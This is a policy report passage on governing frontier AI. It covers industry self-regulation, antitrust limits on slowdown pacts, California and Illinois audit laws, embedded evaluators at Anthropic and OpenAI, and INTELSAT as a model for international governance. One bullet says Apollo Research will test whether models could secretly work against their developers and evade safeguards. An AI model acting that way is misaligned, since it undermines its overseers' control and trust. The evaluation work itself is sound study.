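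Skilled testers are scarce outside the companies. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that companies lend engineers to build the shared equipment and that the government pay for students' training in return for later service. They also want rules on conflicts of interest, so that evaluators don't treat the job as a route to a better-paid one at a developer. Borrowing engineers would help the regulator start sooner, but it would depend on the companies for some of its knowledge, much as the FAA depended on Boeing.

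A body with early access to every leading model would pose a national security problem that FINRA has never had. It would be an obvious target for spies, and its test results could help an attacker. But if the intelligence agencies controlled it, outsiders could learn little about its work. Nguyen and colleagues would have a small group with security clearance pass on intelligence about threats, but wouldn't let the government write the tests. The public would see general ratings, the developer would see confidential findings, and only cleared officials would see the most dangerous details.

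The tests may be the hardest problem. Models soon reach the top score on many benchmarks, evaluators often don't report the uncertainty in their results, and a developer can change a model after it passes. Nguyen and colleagues therefore prefer to certify a company's processes and its continuous monitoring, and to describe early results as provisional. Their advice conflicts with Hassabis's plan for a test that each model must pass. It also risks repeating the weakness of Responsible Care, whose auditors certified management systems with no measurable effect on pollution. Continuous monitoring could do better if it tracked models' behavior as well as companies' procedures.

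The remaining problem is legitimacy. Officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo may not accept the judgment of a body that American companies fund, and the public may distrust one that ignores jobs and privacy. Nguyen and colleagues propose reserving seats for allied governments and public-interest groups and protecting the budget for studies of privacy and other rights.

### FINRA's own record

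Some critics doubt that FINRA is worth copying. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, described large brokerages that find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules. In the earlier model's terms, the penalty is too small relative to the gain. Robinhood's fine was large for a young company but would be negligible for a bank the size of JPMorgan Chase.

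Kahn also describes FINRA's failure to use its power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". In the first year it had this power, FINRA applied the label to no firm. SLCG Economic Consulting used public records of complaints and disciplinary cases to identify at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises lawyers in securities cases and may have judged strictly, but strictness alone can't easily explain why FINRA labeled none.

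Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, found "little evidence" that FINRA can adequately police brokers, even with the SEC behind it. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the group expects an AI version without a public agency behind it to be weaker still. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, wrote for the Roosevelt Institute in September 2026 that self-regulation can be "a small part of a broader regulatory framework" but can't replace one.

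Steele's argument reveals a larger difference between brokers and AI developers. FINRA enforces securities laws that Congress has been writing since the 1930s, so it rarely has to define fraud from scratch. A FINRA for AI would have no comparable federal law to enforce, so it would have to invent the standards, persuade companies to accept them, and then punish companies for breaking them. The criticism of FINRA suggests that the private body is easier to copy than the laws it enforces, though it doesn't show that brokers would behave better without FINRA, since nobody can observe the same industry with no such regulator.

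### Giving public power to a private body

American courts limit how much government power Congress can give to private organisations. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later it upheld a new coal law that let producers propose prices for a public commission to approve or change. The Court accepted this arrangement because the producers assisted the government instead of governing their competitors.

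*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* tested this rule on FINRA. FINRA had ordered Alpine, a small brokerage, to stop certain practices, and then used a fast-track procedure to try to expel it for breaking the order. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington held that Alpine would probably win its argument that this gave a private body too much power. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time to ask for a review had passed. It didn't declare the rest of FINRA's system unlawful, and in 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

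The ruling would matter most in the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan. While companies only volunteer their models, the body has no government power over them. Once it could keep a model off the American market, a refusal might cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars before any government official reviewed it. A court could object to that, as one did to Alpine's expulsion.

Congress could avoid the problem by letting the private body test the model and recommend a decision, while a public agency decides whether to block the model. In an emergency, the agency could issue a short temporary order while it reviewed the evidence. This would bring Hassabis's plan much closer to Amodei's, because a public official would make the final decision in both. But the agency would need its own experts, because if it approved every recommendation without understanding it, the private body would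 in practice be making the decisions.

Congress has fixed such a scheme before. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down a law that let a private authority write safety rules for horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) couldn't change those rules. Within weeks Congress gave the FTC that power. Lawsuits over the authority's enforcement powers continued, so letting a government agency change the rules may not settle every objection.

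### When rivals agree to slow down

A coordinated slowdown could also violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If three developers agreed to delay their next models by six months, customers would have fewer new products to choose from during that time. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat such a pact as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. A law on joint research gives only partial protection. A company that broke the Sherman Act could face government action and private lawsuits for three times the damage.

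A safety motive may not be a defense under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. The society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. A developer that defended a slowdown on the grounds that competition makes AI unsafe would be making a similar argument.

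David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, takes the opposite view in remarks quoted by Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. He argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output in the long run, and that the law allows restrictions necessary for useful cooperation. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks the companies made their case harder by talking about slowing down, when they could have agreed on shared safety tests, with any delay as a side effect.

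Companies can also break competition law by agreeing not to exceed a standard. The European Commission fined car makers that had worked together on emissions technology about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. AI developers that agreed on a common safety standard could face the same charge if they also promised not to exceed it.

The legal dispute became urgent in September 2026, when Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing developers could discuss joint limits on the pace of their work. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of his proposal within hours, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). But OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and did not need a waiver to discuss it.

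The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. Ferguson, who was giving his personal opinion, feared that the combination would protect the largest companies from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it.

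Both sides may be right, but about different kinds of conversations between companies. Two federal agencies said in 2014 that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Developers can therefore warn one another about a dangerous flaw with little legal risk. The legality of an agreement to stop training for three months is much less certain, and the body Hassabis proposes would need the power to arrange such a pause. The Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance and can already review a specific plan before companies carry it out. Its head of antitrust, Stanley Woodward, has offered to meet with frontier developers.

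Government supervision can provide stronger protection from antitrust suits than guidance, but only if the law gives officials real control. In 1963 the Supreme Court allowed an antitrust suit against the New York Stock Exchange for requiring its members to cut their telephone lines to a Texas dealer. The SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. In 1975 the Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the exchange's fixed commission rates, because Congress had given the SEC authority over them and the SEC had actively used it.

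Informal government encouragement is a much weaker defence against antitrust charges than legal authorisation. Oil companies that bought up surplus petrol to raise prices in the 1930s argued that federal officials had known about the scheme and approved it. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1940 because no law had authorised the scheme. AI companies that agreed on a slowdown after an informal request from the White House could be in the same position. They would be safer if Congress let a public agency order a slowdown, or approve one that the private body had proposed, for a fixed time and with published reasons.

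## Private evaluators licensed by the state

An industry-funded regulator such as the one Hassabis proposes would have no competitor, so companies and the public would be stuck with it if its testing was poor. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments license several private regulators, which would compete for companies' business. Gillian Hadfield works at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark's company, Anthropic, would be one of the regulators' customers. California and Illinois have each enacted part of such a system. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to admit outside evaluators, though no law yet requires it.

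### How a regulatory market would work

The government first decides what regulation must achieve. It can set a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. Private regulators, which may be businesses or nonprofits, then apply for a licence by showing that their methods produce that result. Every company covered by the scheme must buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and switch later. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements, monitors the company and can collect fines on the government's authority. The government audits the regulators' results and can suspend or revoke their licences.

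The regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency but not on strictness, because the licence holds them all to the same results. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an early version of the proposal, says the main difference from self-regulation is that the government, not the regulated company, decides what regulation must achieve.

Hadfield and Clark mainly want to address governments' lack of skill and money, which they call the "technical deficit". Legislatures and agencies struggle to turn a broad demand such as "safe" into tests that keep up with AI. They argue that hiring more engineers would not be enough, because public employees have little incentive to take the financial risks that new testing technology requires. A compulsory market would attract investors, along with engineers who now work for AI developers. The scheme also addresses a "democratic deficit",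 in which industry engineers on standards committees decide questions of value, such as what counts as unfair discrimination. But it still depends on a government with the legal authority and the will to make the purchase compulsory and revoke the licences of bad regulators.

Their most relevant example is the danger that somebody uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A group of experts would judge applicants for licenses on the general principle that their testing must justify "high confidence" that a model would resist the best available attempts to extract help with biological toxins. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence, re-examine the licensed companies often at first, and add more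 precise measures as knowledge improved.

Car accidents are common enough that a government can see which regulator's customers crash more often, but biological attacks are too rare to compare red-teaming companies this way. The experts would have to judge the companies' methods instead. If the experts couldn't tell a thorough tester from a careless one, competition on price would favour the careless one.

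A market for private regulators would also have very few customers in frontier AI. Hadfield and Clark warn that two or three developers of a particular type of AI could hardly support several competing regulators. They expect governments to find five or ten regulators easier to watch than 1,000 companies, but that advantage disappears when there are only about five leading developers. The model therefore seems better suited to the many companies that use AI in banking or hiring than to the few that build frontier models.

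Hadfield and Clark would enlarge the market for private regulators by letting a regulator hold licences from several countries. They imagine seven regulators that check facial recognition systems for equal treatment of demographic groups. One country licenses all seven, another rejects the regulator that relies on human juries, and a third accepts only those that test the system in operation. A company could enter all three markets by satisfying one regulator licensed in all of them, while each country kept its own standards. This would give regulators more customers for most kinds of AI, but it would not create more frontier developers.

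### California's designated verifiers

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on private evaluators in September 2026. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI systems' risks. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and can reach conclusions free of the assessed company's control. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing a verifier for reasons such as misrepresenting its qualifications or failing to protect its computer systems.

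The law does not require any AI company to hire a verifier. A company that wants one chooses it and may pay it "reasonable market rates", but cannot make the payment depend on the result. The law gives the verifier no right of access to models or records, so the two sides must settle access in their contract. An audit can give the company a modest legal advantage. If somebody sues the company over harm from its AI, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the company can cite it in its defence but may still lose.

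The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors themselves. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains unusually detailed rules on independence:

- An auditor cannot take a client if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its judgment, although reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such a relationship.
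- It cannot audit a system or control that it materially helped to design or operate.
- It cannot assign somebody who held a responsible job in the audited area at the client during the previous 12 months.
- Its staff cannot seek or accept a job with the client while they are working on the audit.

Under AB 1405, anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and the agency can then investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. But the auditor gives its report to the client, and the law does not require either the auditor or the client to publish it. Legislators also weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with clients. An earlier version barred this for 12 months after the audit, but the final law lets an auditor's staff accept a job as soon as the work is done.

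Another late change narrowed what a covered audit examines. A previous draft of SB 813 defined the audit as a check on whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security. The final version refers to the company's "internal controls, processes, or systems". A designated verifier must be able to assess a model's risks, but an audit as California law defines it could repeat the mistake of Responsible Care's auditors, who checked procedures instead of results.

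### The legal protection that California dropped

Legislators replaced the original text of SB 813, a bill about occupational therapists' records, with a plan for private certification of AI models. The Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. These organisations would have certified models and withdrawn certification from any that failed their requirements. If a certified model later injured somebody, its developer would have had an affirmative defence, allowing it to escape liability by proving that the model was certified at the time. The law firm Pillsbury expected this to reduce regulatory uncertainty and encourage responsible innovation.

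An amendment reduced the defence to a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. By January 2026 the bill no longer included the certifying organisations or the presumption. California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), which names the organisation Fathom as the bill's source, describes a new state commission that would oversee independent verifiers. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the commission would have written minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for companies that wanted to exceed them. Legislators later dropped the commission and gave its remaining work to the existing agency.

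Removing legal protection from the bill was a trade-off. Protection would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification without compelling them. It would also have made lenient certifiers more valuable, because a company that bought a certificate would also have been buying a defence against its victims' claims. The enacted law avoids that danger but gives companies little reason to hire a verifier. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the result a "voluntary flexible framework".

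### The Illinois audit

Illinois took the opposite approach. It requires companies to buy an audit but does not license the auditors. It was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audit requirement begins in 2028, and a developer that passes the law's revenue threshold after that has 90 days to comply.

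The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor does not need prior approval from a public agency, but it must have shown that it can do the work, including by employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

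Auditors have much stronger access than in California. They have a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. But the developer can require auditors to read the materials on company premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking. These precautions make theft less likely, but they could also make it harder for an auditor to support a finding that the developer disputes.

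The auditor's report must say whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. The developer redacts the report itself and must explain what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows.

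The company pays for the audit to meet its legal duty and avoid the penalties, and it may also get an early warning of its own failures. The state gets less than Hadfield and Clark envisaged, because in their scheme elected governments set the results that companies must achieve. The Illinois auditor checks compliance with the statute, which largely means checking whether the developer wrote, published and followed its own safety framework, so an honest auditor can report full compliance even if the framework sets weak thresholds.

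Neither state has therefore created a regulatory market. California has rules for designating private evaluators but does not require developers to hire one. Illinois requires developers to hire an evaluator, but the evaluator does not need a licence. Neither state has set a level of safety that evaluators must ensure. A frontier developer operating in both states could meet Illinois's requirement by hiring an evaluator designated by California, but it does not have to choose a designated one.

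### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised on 12 September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. They could observe training, speak to staff and examine how Anthropic builds and releases models. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly pledged to do the same. Conventional outside testers usually see a finished model for a short time, whereas an embedded evaluator can investigate why a model misbehaved and how the company responded.

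Anthropic's first choice, the consulting company Accenture, showed how hard independence would be. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic would pay for it directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should do no other significant business with the developers they assess. If Accenture performed a covered audit of Anthropic in California after 2028, the companies' business relationship could also fall under AB 1405's ban on conflicts of interest.

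A stronger arrangement followed on 15 October, when Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received office space, company computers and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally protected communications or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears the design could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors. The six must keep their work secret even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

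METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. These terms seem to have taken some negotiation. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites the agency's report from days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

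Anthropic gives other evaluators fewer rights. It plans three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks, started in that tier, reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and can publish without permission.

METR's agreement handles publication better than the Illinois law, which leaves redactions to the developer and doesn't expressly give the auditor a right to dispute them in public. But the Illinois auditor's access will have a legal basis in a statute, while METR depends on Anthropic's consent. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a public authority, so the bank can't choose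 them or send them away.

### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI took longer to put its pledge into practice. In the weeks after making it, the company fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors.

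It signed four agreements on 16 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, known as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes their terms:

- Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
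- Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, with a longer assessment intended for early 2027.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from them, but cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

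Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's September pledge. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal messaging system and can speak only to certain staff, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, which calls for an outside auditor but not for employee-level access. The three fired researchers also saw the agreements as a retreat, and compared with the pledge, they are. The agreements still let outsiders examine training data and unreleased models that they would not normally see.

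### Why a paid evaluator may be lenient

An evaluator that reports bad news may lose its client. A simple model shows when the threat of losing a licence would outweigh that fear. Suppose an evaluator has *n* clients who each pay the same fee, F, and that a client always dismisses it after an unfavourable report. Honesty then costs it F. If it hides the problem it keeps the fee, but there is a chance, *q*, that the state finds out and revokes its licence, which would cost it all its clients, or *n* × F. If nothing else matters to the evaluator, it will be honest when:

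*q* × *n* × F > F, or *q* > 1/*n*

An evaluator with 20 clients should be honest if the state detects more than 5% of false reports. That threshold rises to 20% with five clients and 50% with two. An evaluator with only one client gains nothing from honesty even if the state catches every false report, since it loses that client either way. Real evaluators also care about their reputation and their work, but the model shows why a method that suits an industry with thousands of companies may fail in one with five. If someone other than the client assigned the evaluator and guaranteed its fee, the evaluator would lose nothing by being honest, and even a small chance of detection would be enough to deter false reports.

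Economists have tested this remedy in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India that requires its more polluting plants to commission environmental audits. Under the existing system, plants chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment at 473 plants, conducted with the state's pollution regulator. About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent teams re-measure a sample of their readings. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accuracy.

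Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but re-checks found that about 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants cut their pollution in response by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely plants' readings vary), with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so lack of skill alone does not explain the false reports under the old one.

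The experiment introduced the changes together, so it cannot show whether random assignment, central payment or re-checking had the most effect. Its results still fit the failure of the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which also depended on fees from the companies they rated. Those agencies risked little if they inflated their clients' ratings because, according to Hadfield and Clark, they were shielded from liability for their errors and no government formally supervised them.

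### Remedies in the AI laws

Both states forbid fees that depend on an audit's result and have rules on conflicts of interest. These rules stop a company from openly paying for a favourable report, but not from hiring a different auditor the following year. California can also remove a dishonest auditor from its register, and Illinois makes companies publish redacted reports that outsiders can criticise.

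None of the laws contains the main Gujarat remedies. The company chooses its evaluator and pays it directly, and no agency has to repeat a sample of the evaluator's tests. Nonprofits that use their own funding, as Anthropic has discussed for some of its pilots, would avoid the conflict of interest that fees create. But they would still need the company to grant and renew their access, so they too would have a reason not to offend it.

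A state could pay and assign evaluators without building its own testing laboratory. New York already charges large developers a share of the cost of its AI office, and a similar levy could pay evaluators. An agency could assign each developer an evaluator from a list of qualified organisations. Developers could reasonably object that few organisations are qualified, and that each new one given access to their systems could leak secrets. The agency could partly address this by choosing only evaluators with the right expertise and security, though a very short list would limit random selection.

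Re-checking an AI evaluation would be harder than re-checking an audit in Gujarat, where a second team could measure the same chimney. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative about a model outside the test settings. Two competent, honest evaluators could therefore disagree about how dangerous a model is. An agency could still verify simpler facts, such as whether an evaluator ran the tests it reported and whether it left out bad results. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the evidence for their findings for at least 10 years, but it provides for investigations only after a complaint.

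## Companies as members of international bodies

California and Illinois can regulate developers and evaluators that do business there, but their laws give other countries no say over the same models. Bremmer and Suleyman argued that rules for AI must reach every country and that companies should sign the agreements themselves. Companies cannot easily do that under international law, because states designed treaties for dealing with one another.

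### Treaties, contracts and companies

The 1969 convention that codifies treaty law covers agreements between states, and a 1986 convention covers agreements that include international organisations. Neither covers an agreement with a company. If governments invited OpenAI to sign an AI treaty, its signature would not make it a party under either convention.

Whether an agreement with a company counts as a treaty can determine whether an international court can hear a dispute over it. In 1933, after Britain had taken an earlier dispute to the League of Nations, Iran granted a concession to a British oil company. When Iran nationalised the industry in 1951, Britain argued that the concession was also a treaty between the two governments. The International Court of Justice held in *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co* (1952) that it was only a contract between a government and a foreign company. Because Britain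 was not a party to that contract, it could not rely on the concession to bring Iran before the Court.

Companies usually come under international rules by routes other than membership. A mining company needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority and a sponsoring state to explore the deep seabed. Aircraft makers follow international safety standards because states agree on them and write them into national law. Companies can also sign a separate document alongside the states' agreement, or support the same text as governments, as they did in the Christchurch Call. The Call isn't a treaty and doesn't legally bind either group.

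### INTELSAT's two agreements

The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (INTELSAT) gave companies a stronger position than any of these arrangements did. It owned and ran a global satellite network, at first under interim agreements signed in 1964. The permanent agreements opened for signature in 1971 and took effect in February 1973.

Two linked agreements established INTELSAT, an international satellite organization. States that signed the first, a treaty, became "Parties". The United Nations' text of that treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), required each Party to sign the second, the Operating Agreement, or to choose a telecommunications entity, "public or private", to sign it instead. Whoever signed the Operating Agreement was a "Signatory". National law governed the relationship between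 a Signatory and its state.

Each Signatory put in capital and owned a share of the organisation that roughly matched its share of the traffic. The states met in an Assembly of Parties, which considered general policy and amendments to the treaty. The Signatories met separately and set general rules on charges and access to the satellites. Each state and each Signatory had one vote in its own meeting, and important decisions needed two-thirds of the votes cast.

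A company held its seat only through its state. If the state left, its Signatory left the same day. A Signatory that wanted to leave needed its government to give notice, which also meant that the government accepted the decision. The other Signatories could expel one that broke its obligations, but the expelled Signatory's state then had to take the seat itself, name a replacement or withdraw as well. Other states therefore always knew which government was responsible for a company's seat.

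### How the votes worked

A Board of Governors with about 20 members ran the business. Each governor represented one large Signatory or a group of smaller ones, and the weight of the governor's vote depended on those Signatories' share of the traffic. No governor could cast more than 40% of the total vote, and the treaty divided any excess equally among the others.

The board tried to agree unanimously. If it failed, an important decision needed the support of either at least four governors who held two-thirds of the weighted vote or all but three governors, whatever their share of the vote.

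Suppose a board has 20 governors and one Signatory carries 52% of the traffic. The cap reduces its vote to 40% and gives each of the other 19 governors about 0.6 percentage points more. Those 19 hold 60%, which is less than two-thirds, so the largest Signatory can block a weighted vote by itself. But 17 governors can still pass the decision without it, so it needs three allies to be sure of blocking a decision.

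The interim agreements had favoured the United States much more. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the American share began at 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%, which guaranteed a veto. Fourteen kinds of decision also needed another 12.5% of the vote, so the Americans had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not stop it.

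### Comsat

The American Signatory was the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, which Congress had created in 1962. Telephone and telegraph carriers owned half its shares and the public owned the rest. The president appointed three of its 15 directors. GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, notes that no other founding country chose a private company. Most picked a state-owned telephone operator.

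Comsat also managed the satellite network under a contract that lasted until 1979. During those years it was both the network's largest owner and its largest customer.

The government had some control over Comsat's vote. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (1999) refers to a process by which the government gave Comsat instructions. The committee's bill would have required Comsat to consult officials before any vote on INTELSAT's privatisation and to follow their instructions fully. Officials would not have had to put the instructions in writing, because the committee thought international negotiations moved too fast for that.

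### What ended the arrangement

INTELSAT worked well while it had little competition. In 1988 the American company PanAmSat began launching satellites for a rival global system, and fibre-optic cables took over much of the telephone traffic. Competitors complained that INTELSAT was immune from lawsuits and often paid no tax. INTELSAT's leaders found that decisions among so many governments took too long, and in 1999 they announced that the organization would become a private company.

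The United States also used its market as leverage. The Senate committee proposed barring INTELSAT from selling directly to American customers until it privatised in a way that helped competition, and Congress passed a law to promote privatisation in March 2000. In July 2001 INTELSAT transferred its satellites to a private company. By then it had 148 member countries, according to GAO.

When states gave up their ownership of the satellite company, they kept a small intergovernmental body, now called ITSO, to supervise a few specific duties. The company must maintain global coverage, serve countries that depend on its satellites and give all users access without discrimination (ITSO, 2025). It also accepted limits on what it could charge developing countries.

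### INTELSAT as a model for advanced AI

Forethought, a research organisation, proposes INTELSAT as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. The more common models for such a project are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and CERN, the European physics laboratory. Forethought thinks a commercial precedent fits better because most uses of AGI will probably be commercial.

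Its best evidence is how quickly INTELSAT formed. The United States had hardly thought about an international organisation when Congress passed the 1962 law, yet it signed the interim agreements two years later. It negotiated with a small group of allies and left the hardest questions for later. INTELSAT covered the globe by 1969. The United States could have built the system alone, but sharing control helped it win influence in developing countries.

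The telephone company AT&T had planned medium-altitude satellites that would mainly have connected rich countries. INTELSAT instead chose satellites that stay above a fixed point on the equator, which worked with simpler ground stations and suited poorer countries better. Forethought suggests that an AI project could likewise choose safer applications by funding some and prohibiting others.

The report lists several ways in which AI differs from early satellite technology. Governments developed much of the satellite technology and controlled the rockets, whereas private companies lead AI development and own most of the chips. AI has greater military importance, so governments may be less willing to share it. The United States also depends more on its allies than it did then, especially for Taiwanese chip manufacturing and Dutch chipmaking machines. That gives the allies more bargaining power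 but could slow the talks.

Forethought doesn't claim that an international AGI project would be desirable. Its later, more detailed proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, includes draft treaty text. According to the proposal, most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on AGI and making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

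A commenter on an online version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that a project with many member countries could hardly stop the technology from spreading, and that this might be reason enough to reject it. To address this risk, Forethought proposes limiting full technical access to a few founding members, which would make leaks less likely but give every other country much less than INTELSAT's members received. Instead of creating a joint project, governments could also buy shares in existing developers, which might be quicker if AGI is close.

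INTELSAT is a weaker precedent for regulating AI companies than for building AI together. It owned its satellites, so an expelled company lost its part in running them, but a frontier developer expelled from an AI body would still have its models, staff and data centres. INTELSAT also had little power over rival systems. A member that wanted its own satellites for international public traffic had to consult the organisation first, but INTELSAT could only make a recommendation. The treaty did not apply to separate satellites used solely for national security, and a similar exemption in an AI treaty would leave out some of the most dangerous uses.

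The rule of one Signatory per country would also cause problems. Congress could choose Comsat because it had just created the company for that purpose. The United States now has several competing frontier developers. If it named only one, the others would be outside the agreement, but if it named them all, other countries would object to the extra American votes. The developers might have to share a seat, as INTELSAT's smaller Signatories did on its board.

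### Technical standards and private security

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, lets companies join but gives them fewer rights than states. Only its 194 member states vote on its treaties. A company can pay to become a "Sector Member", which lets it propose technical standards, chair working groups and help to approve recommendations. In the branch that writes telecommunications standards, only states can approve recommendations that affect policy or regulation.

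An AI body could divide its work the same way. Companies would help decide how to measure a model's hacking ability, and states would decide how much ability was too dangerous. But the two roles can be hard to separate. The *Financial Times* reported in 2019 that Chinese companies were shaping ITU standards for facial recognition, which many developing countries adopt as policy.

The private security industry shows how companies can sign a document parallel to one agreed by states. In 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad. The next year, 17 states agreed on the Montreux Document, which restates governments' legal duties over private security companies in war and recommends good practices. It isn't legally binding, and companies cannot join it.

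Companies signed their own code of conduct in 2010, and more than 700 had done so by 2013. An association to monitor compliance with the code began work that September. Governments, companies and civil society groups each hold four of its 12 board seats. Fewer than 150 companies joined the association at the start. Some of the others may have been too small to pay the fees or may have left the business, but the gap suggests that many companies were more willing to sign the code than to have their compliance monitored.

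The association can suspend or expel a member. This does a company little harm unless its customers care, so the US State Department and the Swiss government have made membership a condition of some security contracts. Governments are also large customers for AI, and they could buy models only from developers that had accepted outside monitoring. They could start doing this without a treaty, though a developer with enough private customers could refuse and do without the government's business.

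### Sam Altman's forum

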